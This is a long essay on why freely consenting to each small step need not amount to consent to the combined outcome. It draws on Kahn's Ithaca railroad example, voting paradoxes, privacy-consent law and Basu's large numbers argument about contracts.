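# Consent to separate steps and the outcomes they add up to

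## What consent does, and the problem of outcomes nobody agreed to

People often agree freely to each of many small steps that together produce a result none of them agreed to and many would have turned down. The economist Alfred Kahn gave this pattern one of its names in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". The pattern is a problem for anyone who thinks that free agreement settles whether people have a complaint. If everybody said yes at every step, it is hard to say who wronged whom, or on what grounds anyone can object to the result.

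Kahn's own example was the Lehigh Valley Railroad, which ran the only transport that worked in all weather in Ithaca, New York, where Kahn taught at Cornell University. The trains were slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when conditions allowed, and took the train when conditions were bad. The fares did not cover the cost. According to *A train worth remembering* (2021), the railroad's managers put the loss on all its passenger trains at $4 million a year. They withdrew one Ithaca train, the Black Diamond, in May 1959, but moved another, the Maple Leaf from Toronto to New York, onto the Ithaca branch that same month. Ithaca therefore kept a passenger service until February 1961, not May 1959, the date given in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016). When the service ended, the people who had so often travelled by other means were dismayed.

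Nobody had forced the travelers to drive, but nobody had asked them whether the railway should close, either. In the passage that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn argues that consumers choose an option many times without ever facing the "large decision" that their choices add up to. Sales of single tickets did not reflect what travelers might have paid to keep the trains available. Yet Joskow and Noll recount in *Alfred E. Kahn, 1917‐2010* that Kahn, who later chaired the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal airline regulator at the time, came to think that attempts to improve on imperfect markets often made things worse.

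### What consent changes

A person who consents, in the sense that matters here, voluntarily and knowingly permits someone else to do what would otherwise wrong her. An operation is treatment if the patient agrees to it, but without her agreement the surgeon can face a claim of battery for the same cut, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls this kind of permission "permissive consent" and places it at the centre of medical and sexual ethics. The permission has limits. In an example from *The Scope of Consent*, a woman who lets one visitor into her home has not let in a second or agreed that the first may kiss her.

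A person can also say yes without giving permission. Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, sets out three conditions for valid consent on which most philosophers roughly agree. The person must be competent, meaning mature enough and not seriously drunk or in excruciating pain at the time. She must know the relevant facts, such as the act's purpose and risks. And she must agree without coercion, manipulation or undue persuasion. The knowledge condition extends to the description under which she agrees, so someone who agrees to lend a neighbour a hammer has not agreed to lend an offensive weapon. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), also requires that the person intend to give consent and that what she agrees to be acceptable in itself. This last condition would explain why most legal systems do not enforce a promise to become someone's slave.

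All these conditions concern one person's agreement to one thing at one time. None of them depends on how many other people are agreeing to something similar.

Voluntariness is the condition that causes the most trouble. A person can have a choice and still not act voluntarily, as Basu (2007) shows in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*. As a student in Delhi in 1971, Basu handed his watch to a man with a knife. He could choose between the watch and his life, and giving up the watch, which was cheap and unreliable, was the better option. The robbery was still coercion because Basu had a right to keep both. To decide whether someone chose freely, we first need a view of what that person was entitled to before the offer.

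People who disagree about what each party is entitled to can disagree about whether someone was coerced, even when they have the same facts. Basu describes a landlord who threatens to stop trading with the village merchant if the merchant deals with a labourer who has refused the landlord's terms. The labourer now stands to lose both relationships, so he accepts terms that leave him worse off than if he had only ever dealt with the merchant. The landlord has only decided whom to trade with, which is his right. The philosopher Robert Nozick held that there is no coercion so long as everyone acts within their rights, but Basu thinks the landlord has coerced the labourer. Basu's view depends on the labourer having a claim to what he was earning from the merchant, and a reader who denies that claim will see only hard bargaining. In Kahn's story, no bus company threatened anyone and travellers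 who preferred a warm car to a slow train got what they preferred, so coercion does not explain what went wrong at Ithaca.

Hurtig thinks that the majority is mistaken and that consent never turns a forbidden act into a permitted one. Suppose a tattooist offers someone a large facial tattoo that is expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, that will distress the customer's family, and that the customer will enjoy only briefly. The reasons against it clearly outweigh the reasons for it. A customer who agrees either doesn't see this, and so lacks relevant knowledge, or sees it and is weak-willed, and so, Hurtig argues, is not competent. Either way, the consent is invalid. If the argument generalises, people can validly consent only to acts that the balance of reasons already favoured, so their consent makes no difference to whether those acts are permitted.

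The weak point is the step from weakness of will to incompetence. Hurtig defends it by asking why drunkenness should disqualify a person from consenting, if not because it makes people irrational. But drunkenness disqualifies only past a threshold, and the threshold exists to let people be somewhat foolish and still run their own lives. A person who knowingly gets a bad tattoo has made a mistake, but the tattooist has not assaulted her. If Hurtig were right, though, consent would not settle even the single steps, and one would have to judge both steps and outcomes by the reasons for and against them.

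### Why a voluntary exchange seems to need no further defence

In 1995 a Californian lawyer asked Basu to write to a judge on behalf of a client who had lent an entrepreneur $500,000 at 12% interest to open a restaurant. The borrower fell behind, and the lender sued. The borrower's lawyers then discovered that state law capped interest at 11%, which in their view made the whole contract void. Basu wrote that the cap was unreasonable because two adults had agreed to a loan from which both expected to gain, and that nobody should stop it if it hurt nobody else. Some months later Basu met another economist who had received the same request and written almost the same letter.

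Both were applying what Basu calls the principle of free contract, which holds that nobody, and in particular no government, should stop a voluntary agreement that harms no outsider. Economists usually defend it by arguing that two adults who agree to an exchange presumably both expect to be better off for it. If the exchange has no harmful externalities (effects on people who are not party to it), no outsider loses. The exchange is therefore a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. Forbidding it would deprive the parties of that gain and benefit nobody else.

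The inference assumes that people who expect to gain will actually gain, and they may not. John Stuart Mill worried about this in very long contracts, because people are bad at judging their own well-being over long periods. The problem is small for a loan between business people or a bus ride.

Liberals can also reach the same conclusion without appealing to welfare. If the only people an exchange affects have permitted it, it wrongs none of them, so an official who forbids it has no victim to protect. One can also treat a contract as a promise, which people ought to keep whether or not keeping it makes anyone richer. American courts once took freedom of contract very far. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the Supreme Court relied on it to strike down a legal limit on working hours.

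One objection is that rich and poor do not bargain as equals, and some judges have accepted this as a reason to void a contract. Basu answers that if courts did this routinely, the rich would stop signing contracts with the poor, who would then find it harder to get a loan or a job. That seems right, but it only argues against treating inequality as a general ground for voiding contracts, and courts could still look at particular terms.

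Other cases are harder to dismiss. Until the 1930s, American firms commonly made workers sign away the right to join a union before hiring them. Congress acted against these "yellow-dog contracts" in 1932. Basu also imagines a firm that offers excellent pay and generous benefits but tells applicants that it reserves the right to sexually harass its staff. If some applicants sign anyway, the principle of free contract seems to leave the state no reason to interfere, yet most people would want it to. Basu complains that economists and lawmakers handle such cases ad hoc, banning one practice and allowing another without a rule that separates them. He argues that free contract is a good default, which governments violate too often, but that it has principled exceptions.

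The Ithaca travellers present a different difficulty, because nothing about their contracts is distasteful. When a passenger takes the bus on a fine day, both the passenger and the bus company prefer the trade to no trade. The railroad loses a sale, but it had no right to that passenger's business, and economists do not ordinarily count a sale lost to a competitor as a troubling externality. Other travellers lose nothing they could notice, since one fare did not decide whether the trains ran. Each such journey passes the test, but several years of them together ended the town's train service.

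### Three things that "no one consented" can mean

The natural protest that nobody consented to the closing can mean different things, and its strength depends on which one the speaker intends.

An outcome nobody agreed to may be one that nobody was asked about. On Simmons's account, the travellers did not tacitly consent to the outcome by driving, as a defender of it might claim. He counts silence or inaction as tacit consent only where it amounts to a morally significant choice in a clear and noncoercive choice situation, and someone picking a bus over a train on a dry day in June is not being offered a choice about the railway's future. The railroad did need a public body to consider the larger decision. According to Times News' *On this date*, the Interstate Commerce Commission, a federal regulator, had ruled that the company could end its passenger service at once, and the company's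 president announced on 1 February 1961 that the trains would run until Friday midnight, to give patrons "a chance to readjust". Simmons's account makes it doubtful that this ruling could stand in for the travellers' own agreement, since he holds that even a majority's authority over a person seems to depend on that person's earlier consent to be governed by it.

A person can consent without being asked. Hurtig takes consent to be a state of mind, separate from reporting it. On this view, a host who writes on Monday to say that a guest may stay has consented on Monday, even if the letter arrives on Wednesday. The philosopher John Kleinig, whom Hurtig is answering, holds that a person has not consented until they communicate it. If Hurtig is right, a traveller who privately accepted the loss of the trains did consent to it, though the dismay in Ithaca suggests that few travellers accepted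 it.

Someone who says that no one consented may instead mean that no one had the power to refuse. Suppose a traveller had seen the closing coming and bought a train ticket for every journey she made. The trains would still have stopped on the same night. Asking her opinion would not have helped, because her refusal would have had no effect. Nobody was threatening her, so this is not coercion as the validity conditions describe it. Other people may still have had the power she lacked. The commission might have ruled the other way, and the travellers might have kept the trains in business if they had all acted together, but no single traveller could have prevented the closing by refusing. Whether she should have had that power is a further question, because her refusal would then have bound the railroad to go on losing money, and the railroad's consent matters too.

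The last possibility, that everyone would have refused if asked, is much harder to establish because it is a claim about what people would have done. In the sentence that Futility Closet quotes, Kahn denies only that the same consumers would *necessarily* have voted for the outcome. When he went on to argue that the travellers had really lost something, he tested this by asking himself what he would have pledged each year to keep the service. Dismay is weaker evidence, since people can feel it without giving anything up. A vote to keep the trains would have had to settle who would cover the losses, and a town that votes for trains in general may vote against them at a stated price per household. Voters would also have disagreed with each other if they included residents who never took the train.

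Simmons counts hypothetical consent as a justification by consent only when it rests on what an actual person would have agreed to had she been able, as when doctors treat someone who is unconscious. He thinks anyone who appeals instead to what people would have agreed to if pressed is arguing that the arrangement is good or acceptable. By the same reasoning, a person who condemns the closing because the travellers would have voted against it is mostly saying, in terms of consent, that the outcome was bad for them.

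An outcome can fit some of the three meanings and not others. A town might lose its last blacksmith without anyone having raised the matter, though its residents, if asked, might have let him go without much regret. A passenger who reads on Wednesday that the trains stop on Friday knows what is happening but can do nothing about it. And people can have the collective power to refuse a result they are sure they would hate, yet still arrive at it because no occasion to use that power came up.

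The travellers' consent to each journey was about as good as consent can be, but that leaves open whether people can also use consent to judge where the journeys led. If they can, somebody has to work out whom to ask, what to ask them, and what should happen when one person says no. If they can't, people who object to the loss of a railway, or to gradual disempowerment (the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state through step-by-step adoption of AI), need some other standard.

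## Why consent to each step is not consent to the sum

Someone who wanted to defend the closing of the Ithaca trains by appeal to consent could put the case like this:

1. Everyone who took part in a step towards the outcome validly consented to that step.
2. The outcome consists of nothing more than what the steps brought about.
3. Whoever consents to each of several acts also consents to what those acts bring about together.
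4. So everyone consented to the outcome, and it wrongs nobody.

Some important political arguments take this form. According to a review of the philosopher Serena Olsaretti's book *Liberty, Desert, and the Market*, libertarians defend a free-market society by arguing that people in it have consented to nearly all the interferences they face. To move from consent to single transactions to consent to a whole society, they need something like premise 3.

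Premise 3 is false, though premise 1 may well be true of a bus ticket and premise 2 can be accepted for the sake of argument. A diner who can afford any dish on the menu usually can't afford all of them. Similarly, a person can consent to each step without consenting to the outcome they add up to. What a person's consent permits depends on what she agreed to, whose rights were hers to waive, and when she agreed.

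### What the agreement covers

Suppose a woman signs up to give blood at ten clinics. Each form covers one unit, a little under half a litre, on a date the clinic will choose. All ten clinics call her in the same week, and she goes to each one. Ten units is about as much blood as an adult body holds, so giving that much in a week could kill her.

She did not agree to lose ten units in a week, because nobody proposed it. But she may still have permitted it, since people permit many things they have never thought about. Neil Manson, in *The Scope of Consent*, imagines a patient who lets a clinician take her blood, not knowing that the syringe comes from Scotland. She can't have agreed to a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician has done nothing wrong. Manson argues that this is because no rule forbids touching people with Scottish objects as such. The patient needs only to know that the clinician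 will do something that would normally breach her rights, in this case puncture her skin, and to intend to allow it.

On that account, the ten units are unlike the syringe. Draining someone's blood is forbidden under that description, so a person can permit it only if they have it in mind. The donor had only routine donations in mind. If one doctor ran all ten clinics and arranged the dates, he could not defend himself by producing ten signed consent forms.

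But if ten strangers ran the clinics and none knew about the others, each did exactly what the donor had allowed, even though she never permitted the combined harm she suffered. So the failure of premise 3 doesn't by itself show that anyone is to blame.

A bad outcome also doesn't cancel the consents that led to it. In another of Manson's examples, a woman agrees to casual sex with a man who takes this as a sign of commitment and pesters her for weeks. She would have refused if she had known, but her consent was still valid. In the same way, the donor's ten consents can all be valid even though the week was a disaster.

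People can consent to a sum of steps if someone describes the sum to them. Biobanks, which store blood and tissue samples for research, ask donors to permit a wide range of studies not yet designed. Manson thinks a donor can consent to this, because all consent involves ignorance of countless details. Her permission still doesn't let the biobank sell her data or pass it to the police or insurers. The blood donor could likewise have agreed to give ten units over two years, or made each consent conditional on what the other clinics were doing. The ordinary form mentions only one unit and one clinic, so it doesn't cover either arrangement.

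### Other people's rights

A person's consent normally affects only what others owe to her. Parents can allow a doctor to treat their own young child but not the neighbours' child. Consent can also be clear in content but have no effect. If two people own a camera together and one secretly sells it, the other can still tell someone "yes, borrow it", but this gives the borrower no permission, because the speaker can no longer give it.

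A bus passenger and a bus company can make agreements for themselves, but neither can waive anything on behalf of a third traveller who depends on the train. Selling ten thousand bus tickets doesn't change this, because each ticket covers only the company and the passenger who buys it.

The defender can reply that the third traveller had no right to a train, so nobody needed her permission. That may be correct. G. A. Cohen and Robert Nozick disagreed about whether outsiders have any claim against other people's free exchanges. But this reply no longer relies on consent. It justifies the closing on the ground that the traveller had no claim, and it would be just as good if nobody had consented to anything.

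### People who come later

In Manson's example, a man asks a woman "May I kiss you?", hears "Oh yes, darling, do!", and then leaves the room. If he comes back after a trip round the block, perhaps he may still kiss her. After a week's holiday that is doubtful, and after twenty years it would be absurd for him to say that she had already agreed. She never mentioned a time limit, but both understood that she meant now. A series of small steps can take decades, and consent given in the early years may not cover what people do near the end.

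Many of the people who live with the result were also unable to consent to the steps. A student who arrived at Cornell in the autumn of 1961 had bought none of the bus tickets that helped end the train service that February. A child who was six at the time could not have given valid consent, and her parents' power to consent for her did not extend to the rest of her life.

Nobody consents to the world she inherits. Had the railway survived, the student of 1961 would not have consented to its existence either. Later people's lack of consent therefore can't make an outcome wrong, or every outcome would be wrong. But nobody can dismiss the student's complaint on the grounds that people agreed to the outcome, since she was not one of them.

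The donor would have learned about the other clinics from a longer form, and a wider consultation could have included the third traveller, but nobody in 1955 could have consulted people born in 1965.

### Three voters and three proposals

In voting, one can count exactly how much support the steps had and how much the sum had. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998), in *The paradox of multiple elections*, consider people who vote yes (Y) or no (N) on several proposals at once. Three voters and three proposals are enough to produce the effect.

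| | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | Y | Y | N |
| Second voter | Y | N | Y |
| Third voter | N | Y | Y |
| Result | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 | passes 2–1 |

The three of them have adopted the package YYY, for which nobody voted.

Brams and colleagues also measure where the support for YYY came from. A package gains one point for each proposal on which a ballot agrees with it and loses one for each disagreement. The package that wins proposal by proposal always has the highest total. Here the ballot YYN gives YYY 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 point, and the other two ballots give it 1 point each, for a total of 3. A single voter who wanted the whole package would also have given it 3 points by voting YYY. Someone who sees only the totals for each proposal can't tell whether people wanted the whole package or each wanted two-thirds of it.

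The paradox requires at least three yes-or-no questions. With two, adding up the winning margins shows that YY can win only if more people vote YY than NN, so a winning YY never comes last. The outcome can be worse with four questions than with three. Suppose two voters choose each of YYYN, YYNY, YNYY and NYYY, and three more choose NNNN. Every proposal passes by 6 votes to 5, so YYYY wins, again with no votes at all, even though NNNN has more votes than any other package.

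This does not yet show that the voters dislike what they got. Brams and colleagues point out that a package can be nobody's first choice and still be one that most people would prefer to the alternatives. But it is easy to choose payoffs that make everyone dislike it. Suppose that, in the three-voter case, each proposal is worth $300 to each of its two supporters and costs the third voter $700. Each voter gains $600 from the two proposals she supported and loses $700 on the one she opposed. All three are $100 worse off than if they had rejected everything, although each voted for her own interests every time.

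Weaker versions of this occur in real votes. In November 1990, about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County decided on 28 statewide propositions, and none of them chose the combination that won in the county. There were more than 268 million possible combinations, so most were bound to get no votes. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are better evidence. Majorities in the county approved the first and third and rejected the second, a combination that fewer than 6% of voters had chosen, while 26% had voted for all three and 25% against all three. In 1993 the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement, though only 18% of members supported both.

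The comparison with consent is limited because each proposal in the three-voter example passed over one voter's opposition, and an outvoted person has not consented. If all three had voted yes every time, YYY would have had three votes and there would be no paradox. The example shows that approval of each step doesn't amount to approval of the sum when different people approve different steps. Most chains of small decisions work this way. The people who took the bus in March, for example, were not all the same people who took it in July.

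### Whether people accept what they can foresee

A defender can give up premise 3 and argue instead that people who knowingly go ahead accept the foreseeable results, whatever the form in front of them says. By her fifth clinic, the donor knew how much blood she had lost, and she gave more. A traveller who had read about the railroad's losses and kept driving knew roughly what would follow. This objection is serious because we do expect gamblers to pay their losses, and if people never had to bear the results they foresaw, someone else would have to bear them.

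Foreseeing a result is not the same as permitting it. A man who walks home through a park where robberies are common can foresee being robbed, but he hasn't given the robber permission. Someone who says that people accept the results they foresee must therefore mean that they have to bear those results without complaint, and that claim needs its own argument.

Olsaretti explains why consent to each step is not consent to the sum in *Responsibility and the Consequences of Choice* (2009). Many egalitarians think an inequality is fair if it traces back to people's own choices. She replies that we can know that someone chose without knowing what should follow from the choice. Any theory of justice also needs what she calls a principle of stakes, an account of what consequences choices should have. Elford describes it as specifying the costs and gains people ought to be responsible for as a result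 of choosing.

Suppose a city announces that it will keep any car left across a driveway, and within a month every driver knows this. Someone who then blocks a driveway for five minutes has chosen freely and could foresee losing the car, but that doesn't make losing it a fair penalty. If the city had set a $50 fine instead, the same driver making the same choice would have foreseen the fine. Drivers can foresee whatever penalty they know is in force, so the fact that they could foresee it doesn't show that it is the right one.

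Olsaretti also holds that desert can't tell us what the stakes should be, but *Can Desert Solve the Problem of Stakes?* (2018) defends a version of desert that can. This dispute is about which principle to adopt, and the objector needs one either way. Eyal, in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice*, goes further against the objector, holding that a disadvantage can remain unjust even if a person freely chose to risk it.

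Olsaretti's point doesn't show that the travellers of Ithaca should have kept their trains. It may have been fairer for people who mostly drove to lose the service than for the railroad to keep paying for it. But that argument is about how to divide a loss fairly, and it doesn't depend on what the travellers agreed to.

### Consent in data protection law

Data protection law is a good test case because it relies on consent to an enormous number of small steps. In the United States, a company typically posts a privacy notice and treats people as having consented if they keep using its service or don't opt out. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter. Where a company relies on consent, people must agree by a clear action, such as ticking a box. In both systems, each consent applies to one organisation's handling of one person's data.

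In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012, published in the Harvard Law Review in 2013), the legal scholar Solove argued that privacy self-management, in which people decide for themselves whether to consent to each use of their data, can't give them real control. Some of the obstacles are familiar, such as notices that hardly anyone reads, but others would remain even if everyone were rational and well informed. One of these is the problem of aggregation. A person reveals one harmless fact and later another, and someone combines the two to work out a sensitive fact that she never disclosed.

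In a longer version of the example, Solove imagines a person who gives away 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without coming to any harm. She then reveals one more, as innocuous as the rest. A new algorithm combines it with things she disclosed years before and deduces another fact about her, which harms her. Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. AOL once released search records without users' names, and a reporter identified one user from her searches.

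The same person consented every time, so the problem lies in what she consented to. She agreed to disclose each fact but never agreed to disclose what follows from all of them together. The objection that she should have foreseen the result is also weak, because the algorithm did not exist when she revealed most of the facts. Solove adds that fact 50,002 might benefit her, for instance by showing that she was at risk of a deadly disease. That makes the problem harder, because if she protected herself by refusing every disclosure, she would also give up benefits that she can't foresee.

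Asking her again at each new use would bring each consent closer to what happens to the data, but it would leave her less able to think about any of the requests. People already face more of them than they can handle. Solove compares them to a student with five or six teachers, each of whom assigns a reasonable amount of reading for the evening. He cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy on the sites people visit in a year would cost $781 billion in lost productivity.

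In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) point out that one person's data often reveals something about other people, which lowers the price at which those others will sell their own. This is a reason to distrust low prices as evidence that people don't care much about privacy. A sceptic might rely on that evidence because people say they value privacy and then give their data away for almost nothing, and economists often treat what people do as better evidence than what they say.

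The paper's simplest example has one platform and two users who are so alike that data about either is nearly as good as data about both. The platform values what it learns about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at ½, so she is willing to sell her data. The platform then knows almost everything about the second user too. He may value his privacy very highly, but he has almost none left to protect, so he will sell his data for almost nothing. Once he sells, his data reveals the first user, and her price falls to almost nothing as well.

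In the model, a user accepts a price *p* when

*p* ≥ *v* × (what the platform learns about her if she shares − what it learns if she does not),

where *v* is the value she puts on her privacy. If other people have already given her away, the difference in the brackets is close to zero, and so is the price, however large *v* is. Her cheap "yes" shows that refusing would have done her little good. It is no evidence that she doesn't mind.

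If the second user values his privacy at no more than 1, the platform gains at least as much from the data as he loses, so the outcome is efficient even though the platform keeps nearly all the gain. If he values it at 5, the platform gains about 2 from the two users, who together lose about 5.5, so the trades destroy value overall. Each trade still looks acceptable to the person who makes it, given what the other is doing. Acemoglu and colleagues find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse, and that under some conditions closing the market in data would leave people better off. They also propose an intermediary that would remove what each user's data reveals about others before passing the data on.

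This is a model, and how often real users resemble this pair is an empirical question. It is useful to the argument about consent because so little goes wrong at each step. Nobody deceives the users, they understand the trade, and each sells only their own data. But the first user's sale exposes the second user, whose privacy she cannot protect or give up by consenting.

By 2024 Solove had largely given up on repairing privacy consent. In *Murky Consent*, he argues that most of it is a fiction under both the American and European approaches, and that the law should stop treating it as all or nothing. Under his proposal, a click would give a company only a weak licence that regulators could revoke. The company would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, be loyal to them, and avoid unreasonable risk. He would not abolish consent, because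 some people want to trade their data for discounts or free services and should be able to.

Only one of the four duties concerns how a company obtains consent. The other three concern what it does afterwards, and Solove says that since the law only pretends that people consent, it should make sure that what they "consent" to is good. This looks like an improvement for aggregation inside one company, because a company that pieces together a damaging secret could breach its duties even if its customer had agreed to every step. It is less clear how the duties would deal with harm that comes from many companies at once, each taking a reasonable risk, because they restrict what each company does without limiting how many companies add to the harm. Solove had earlier compared privacy harms to bee stings, which are minor one at a time but can kill in their hundreds.

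In *Disconsents*, the law professors Levinson and Pozen (2026) argue that privacy is one case of a much wider crisis, by which they mean a loss of public confidence. Over the past fifty years, they say, American law has increasingly relied on consent, while inequality, political polarisation and research on how badly people make decisions have made it harder to believe in the consent that the law accepts. They find this pattern in plea bargaining, employment, sexual relations, intellectual property, constitutional law and international treaties. They know of no polling that measures this loss of confidence over time, so they rely on other signs, including the many scholars who have announced a crisis of consent in their own fields.

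Levinson and Pozen sort the possible responses into four groups. Lawmakers can lower the standard and count a click as consent, as they mostly do. They can drop consent and regulate directly. They can tighten the rules on valid consent, as the GDPR does. Or they can change the background conditions, for example by breaking up the market power of the largest technology companies so that users have a real choice. Levinson and Pozen generally prefer this last response. They also think the case for relying on consent is weakest where consent is mainly a means to another end and keeps failing to achieve that end, and they suggest data privacy as an example.

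Most of Levinson and Pozen's diagnosis concerns the quality of single consents: people are ill informed, tired or without alternatives. Better background conditions would help with all of these problems, but they would not change the result in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the users already understand the trade and the first user would sell even to a small and polite platform. Levinson and Pozen recognise this in a footnote, writing that individual control over data "can never be a fully adequate solution", because some of the harm from disclosing data falls on other people.

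Some measures that strengthen one kind of consent weaken another. An American union can bargain for better terms partly because it collects fees from all the workers it represents, including those who would rather not pay. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that public-sector unions could not take these fees from employees who had not agreed to them. The ruling protected each employee's right to refuse the fee, but it also made it harder for employees to bargain together over their terms of work.

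## How steps that seem to harm no one can leave everyone worse off

Consenting to each step in a series is not the same as consenting to the combined outcome, but one might expect benefits to add up more reliably than consent does. On fairly ordinary assumptions, there is a short proof that if every step makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, the whole series does too.

Suppose that in a series of states S₀, S₁, S₂, ..., Sₙ, each state after S₀ is a Pareto improvement on the one before, judged by the same people with the same preferences throughout. Each person then finds S₁ at least as good as S₀, and S₂ at least as good as S₁. If their preferences are transitive, they also find S₂ at least as good as S₀. Repeating the argument shows that they find Sₙ at least as good as S₀, so nobody ends up worse off.

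Somebody also ends up better off. At least one person strictly preferred S₁ to S₀, and he finds Sₙ at least as good as S₁. If he also found S₀ at least as good as Sₙ, then by transitivity he would find S₀ at least as good as S₁, which contradicts his strict preference for S₁. So he strictly prefers Sₙ to S₀, and Sₙ is a Pareto improvement on S₀.

When a series of agreed steps ends badly, then, one of the assumptions must have failed. There are six main ways this can happen:

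- The steps harm outsiders, such as the traveller who depends on the train.
- People compare each step with a present that has already got worse, and not with the start. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model of the data market, the second user sells his data for almost nothing because the first user's sale has already exposed him. Races to the bottom, in which competitors keep lowering a standard, consist largely of such steps.
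- Differences too small to notice add up. Someone who can't tell S₁ from S₀, or S₂ from S₁, may still be able to tell S₂ from S₀ and dislike the change.
- Preferences change along the way. A musician who takes one advertising job after another for the money may end up content with a career that would have appalled her at twenty.
- The population changes. The Cornell student of 1961 gained nothing from other people's bus journeys in the 1950s, but she lived in the town without trains.
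- People are mistaken about what a step will do to them, as the blood donor was when she signed ten forms.

Most of these give a government a familiar reason to step in, such as an externality or invalid consent. Unnoticed differences are a harder case, because everyone involved could truthfully say at each step that they had no complaint. Basu built his main exception to the principle of free contract on this possibility. His large numbers argument holds that each contract of some kind can be acceptable even though the whole class of them is not. He credits the idea to the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined torturers each adding too little pain for a victim to notice. Basu set out to show that such a class of contracts is logically possible even when no single contract affects anyone outside it.

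### Infinitely many players, then three

Basu's first game has infinitely many players, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each decides whether to sign a contract, which might be for a job that exposes them to sexual harassment. Odd-numbered players would rather sign and even-numbered players would rather not. Each player's welfare also includes a part that is the same for everyone, which is high if only finitely many players sign and low if infinitely many do. Suppose this common part is 10 when it is high and 4 when it is low, and that signing adds 2 to an odd-numbered player's welfare and subtracts 2 from an even-numbered player's.

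One more signature can't turn a finite number into an infinite one, so no player's decision affects anybody else. Every odd-numbered player therefore signs. Since infinitely many players have signed, the common part is 4, and the odd-numbered players get 6 while the even-numbered ones get 4. If the law had forbidden the contract, everyone would have had 10.

If one odd-numbered player gets an exception to the ban, that player rises to 12 and everyone else stays at 10. Each further exception has the same effect, so an official who approves every Pareto improvement has no grounds for refusing any of them. But if all the odd-numbered players get one, everybody is worse off than under the ban.

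This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only chains that have a last step. After any finite number of exceptions, everyone is still at 10 or 12. The common part drops to 4 only when the exceptions never end, and no real population can grant endless exceptions. In 1990 the philosopher David Lewis raised objections to this use of infinity with Basu. Basu's second game has only three players.

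To get a similar result with three people, Basu drops transitivity for indifference but keeps it for strict preference, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z must still prefer x to z. Most people, for example, don't care whether their coffee contains *n* grains of sugar or *n* + 1, but they do care whether it contains none or several thousand. Economists call such preferences quasi-transitive.

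Write 1 for signing and 0 for refusing, so that (1,0,0) means that only the first player has signed. Each player prefers to sign, whatever the others do. No player notices any difference when one other player signs. But all three prefer (0,0,0), where nobody has signed, to (1,1,1), where everybody has. They can still get from one to the other like this:

(0,0,0) → (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1)

At each arrow one player gains and the other two are indifferent, so each move is a Pareto improvement. Yet all three players prefer the first state to the last. Returning to the start would also be a Pareto improvement, so someone who approved every Pareto improvement could send the players round the circle forever. Basu's definition of the Pareto principle allows for this by making an exception where repeated use of the principle leaves people worse off than when they started. He adds that an adviser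 who considered each player separately would tell each to sign, but an adviser who had to choose a single rule for all of them would tell them not to.

A version with numbers makes the losses easier to follow. Five workers each gain 1.5 by signing a contract and lose 0.9 for each other worker who signs. None of them can notice a difference smaller than 1. (Three workers would be too few here, because two unnoticeable losses can't outweigh a noticeable gain by a noticeable amount.)

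| Signatures so far | Each worker who has signed | Each worker who has not |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −1.8 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −3.6 |
| 5 | −2.1 | – |

Each signature moves the signer up by 1.5, which she notices, and moves each of the others down by 0.9, which they don't, so it seems to harm no one. After five signatures, every worker is at −2.1, a noticeable loss compared with the start.

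The workers could see this before the end. After two signatures, the three who haven't signed are 1.8 below where they began, which they would notice if they compared their position with the start instead of the previous step. But noticing would not give any one of them a reason to refuse. The fifth worker is at −3.6 before she signs and −2.1 after, so refusing would leave her worse off than signing.

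### Harassment clauses and yellow-dog contracts

Basu uses the argument to explain why a state might forbid his imagined firm's harassment clause, even though applicants sign it knowingly. On his account, the ban exists to protect other workers, not the one who signs. He says that if a worker accepts a dangerous job for extra money, nobody else has the standing to stop him, and courts should not treat him as the victim. The victims are other workers, especially those who strongly dislike such jobs, who may lose out when many people accept them.

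The large numbers argument supports the ban, but for a reason many of the ban's supporters would consider irrelevant. If only one firm in the country offered the clause, the argument would give the state no ground for intervening, yet most people would still think the firm's manager should not harass employees. Basu would have to say either that they are wrong or that they are relying on a moral principle he has chosen not to use. He wants an argument that someone committed to the Pareto principle could accept, which limits what he can say about a single harassed employee.

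Yellow-dog contracts, which forbid workers to join a union, suit the argument better. A worwho signs one may gain, and so may her employer. But if the law allows such contracts, many firms will offer them, and pay and conditions in jobs without the clause may get worse. Workers who care a great deal about being able to join a union could then be worse off than if nobody had been allowed to sign that right away. On this reasoning, Congress could object to these contracts in general, as it did in the Norris–La Guardia Act, without holding that any particular worker had made a bad bargain.

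Whether the terms of other jobs actually deteriorate in this way is an empirical question. Basu claims only to have shown that it is logically possible, and says that showing it happens would require a realistic model of the labour market. He applies the same standard to export-processing zones, the special industrial areas where some developing countries let firms demand that workers give up collective bargaining. If neither the large numbers argument nor any other argument compatible with the Pareto principle applied there, he would allow the contracts. He thinks that banning them would then probably hurt the workers the ban was meant to help.

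Basu offers one other argument, which depends on an economy having more than one stable outcome. He and the economist Pham Hoang Van argued in 1998 that a poor country might have two equilibria, one with low adult wages in which parents send their children to work, and one with high wages in which children don't work. Stopping one child from working would only make that child's family poorer, but a ban on all child labour would leave employers short of workers and push up adult wages, perhaps by enough that parents would no longer want their children to work. Employers may lose, so the ban need not be a Pareto improvement. But in Basu's competitive model neither equilibrium is better for everyone, so opponents can't reject the ban on the ground that it leaves everyone worse off.

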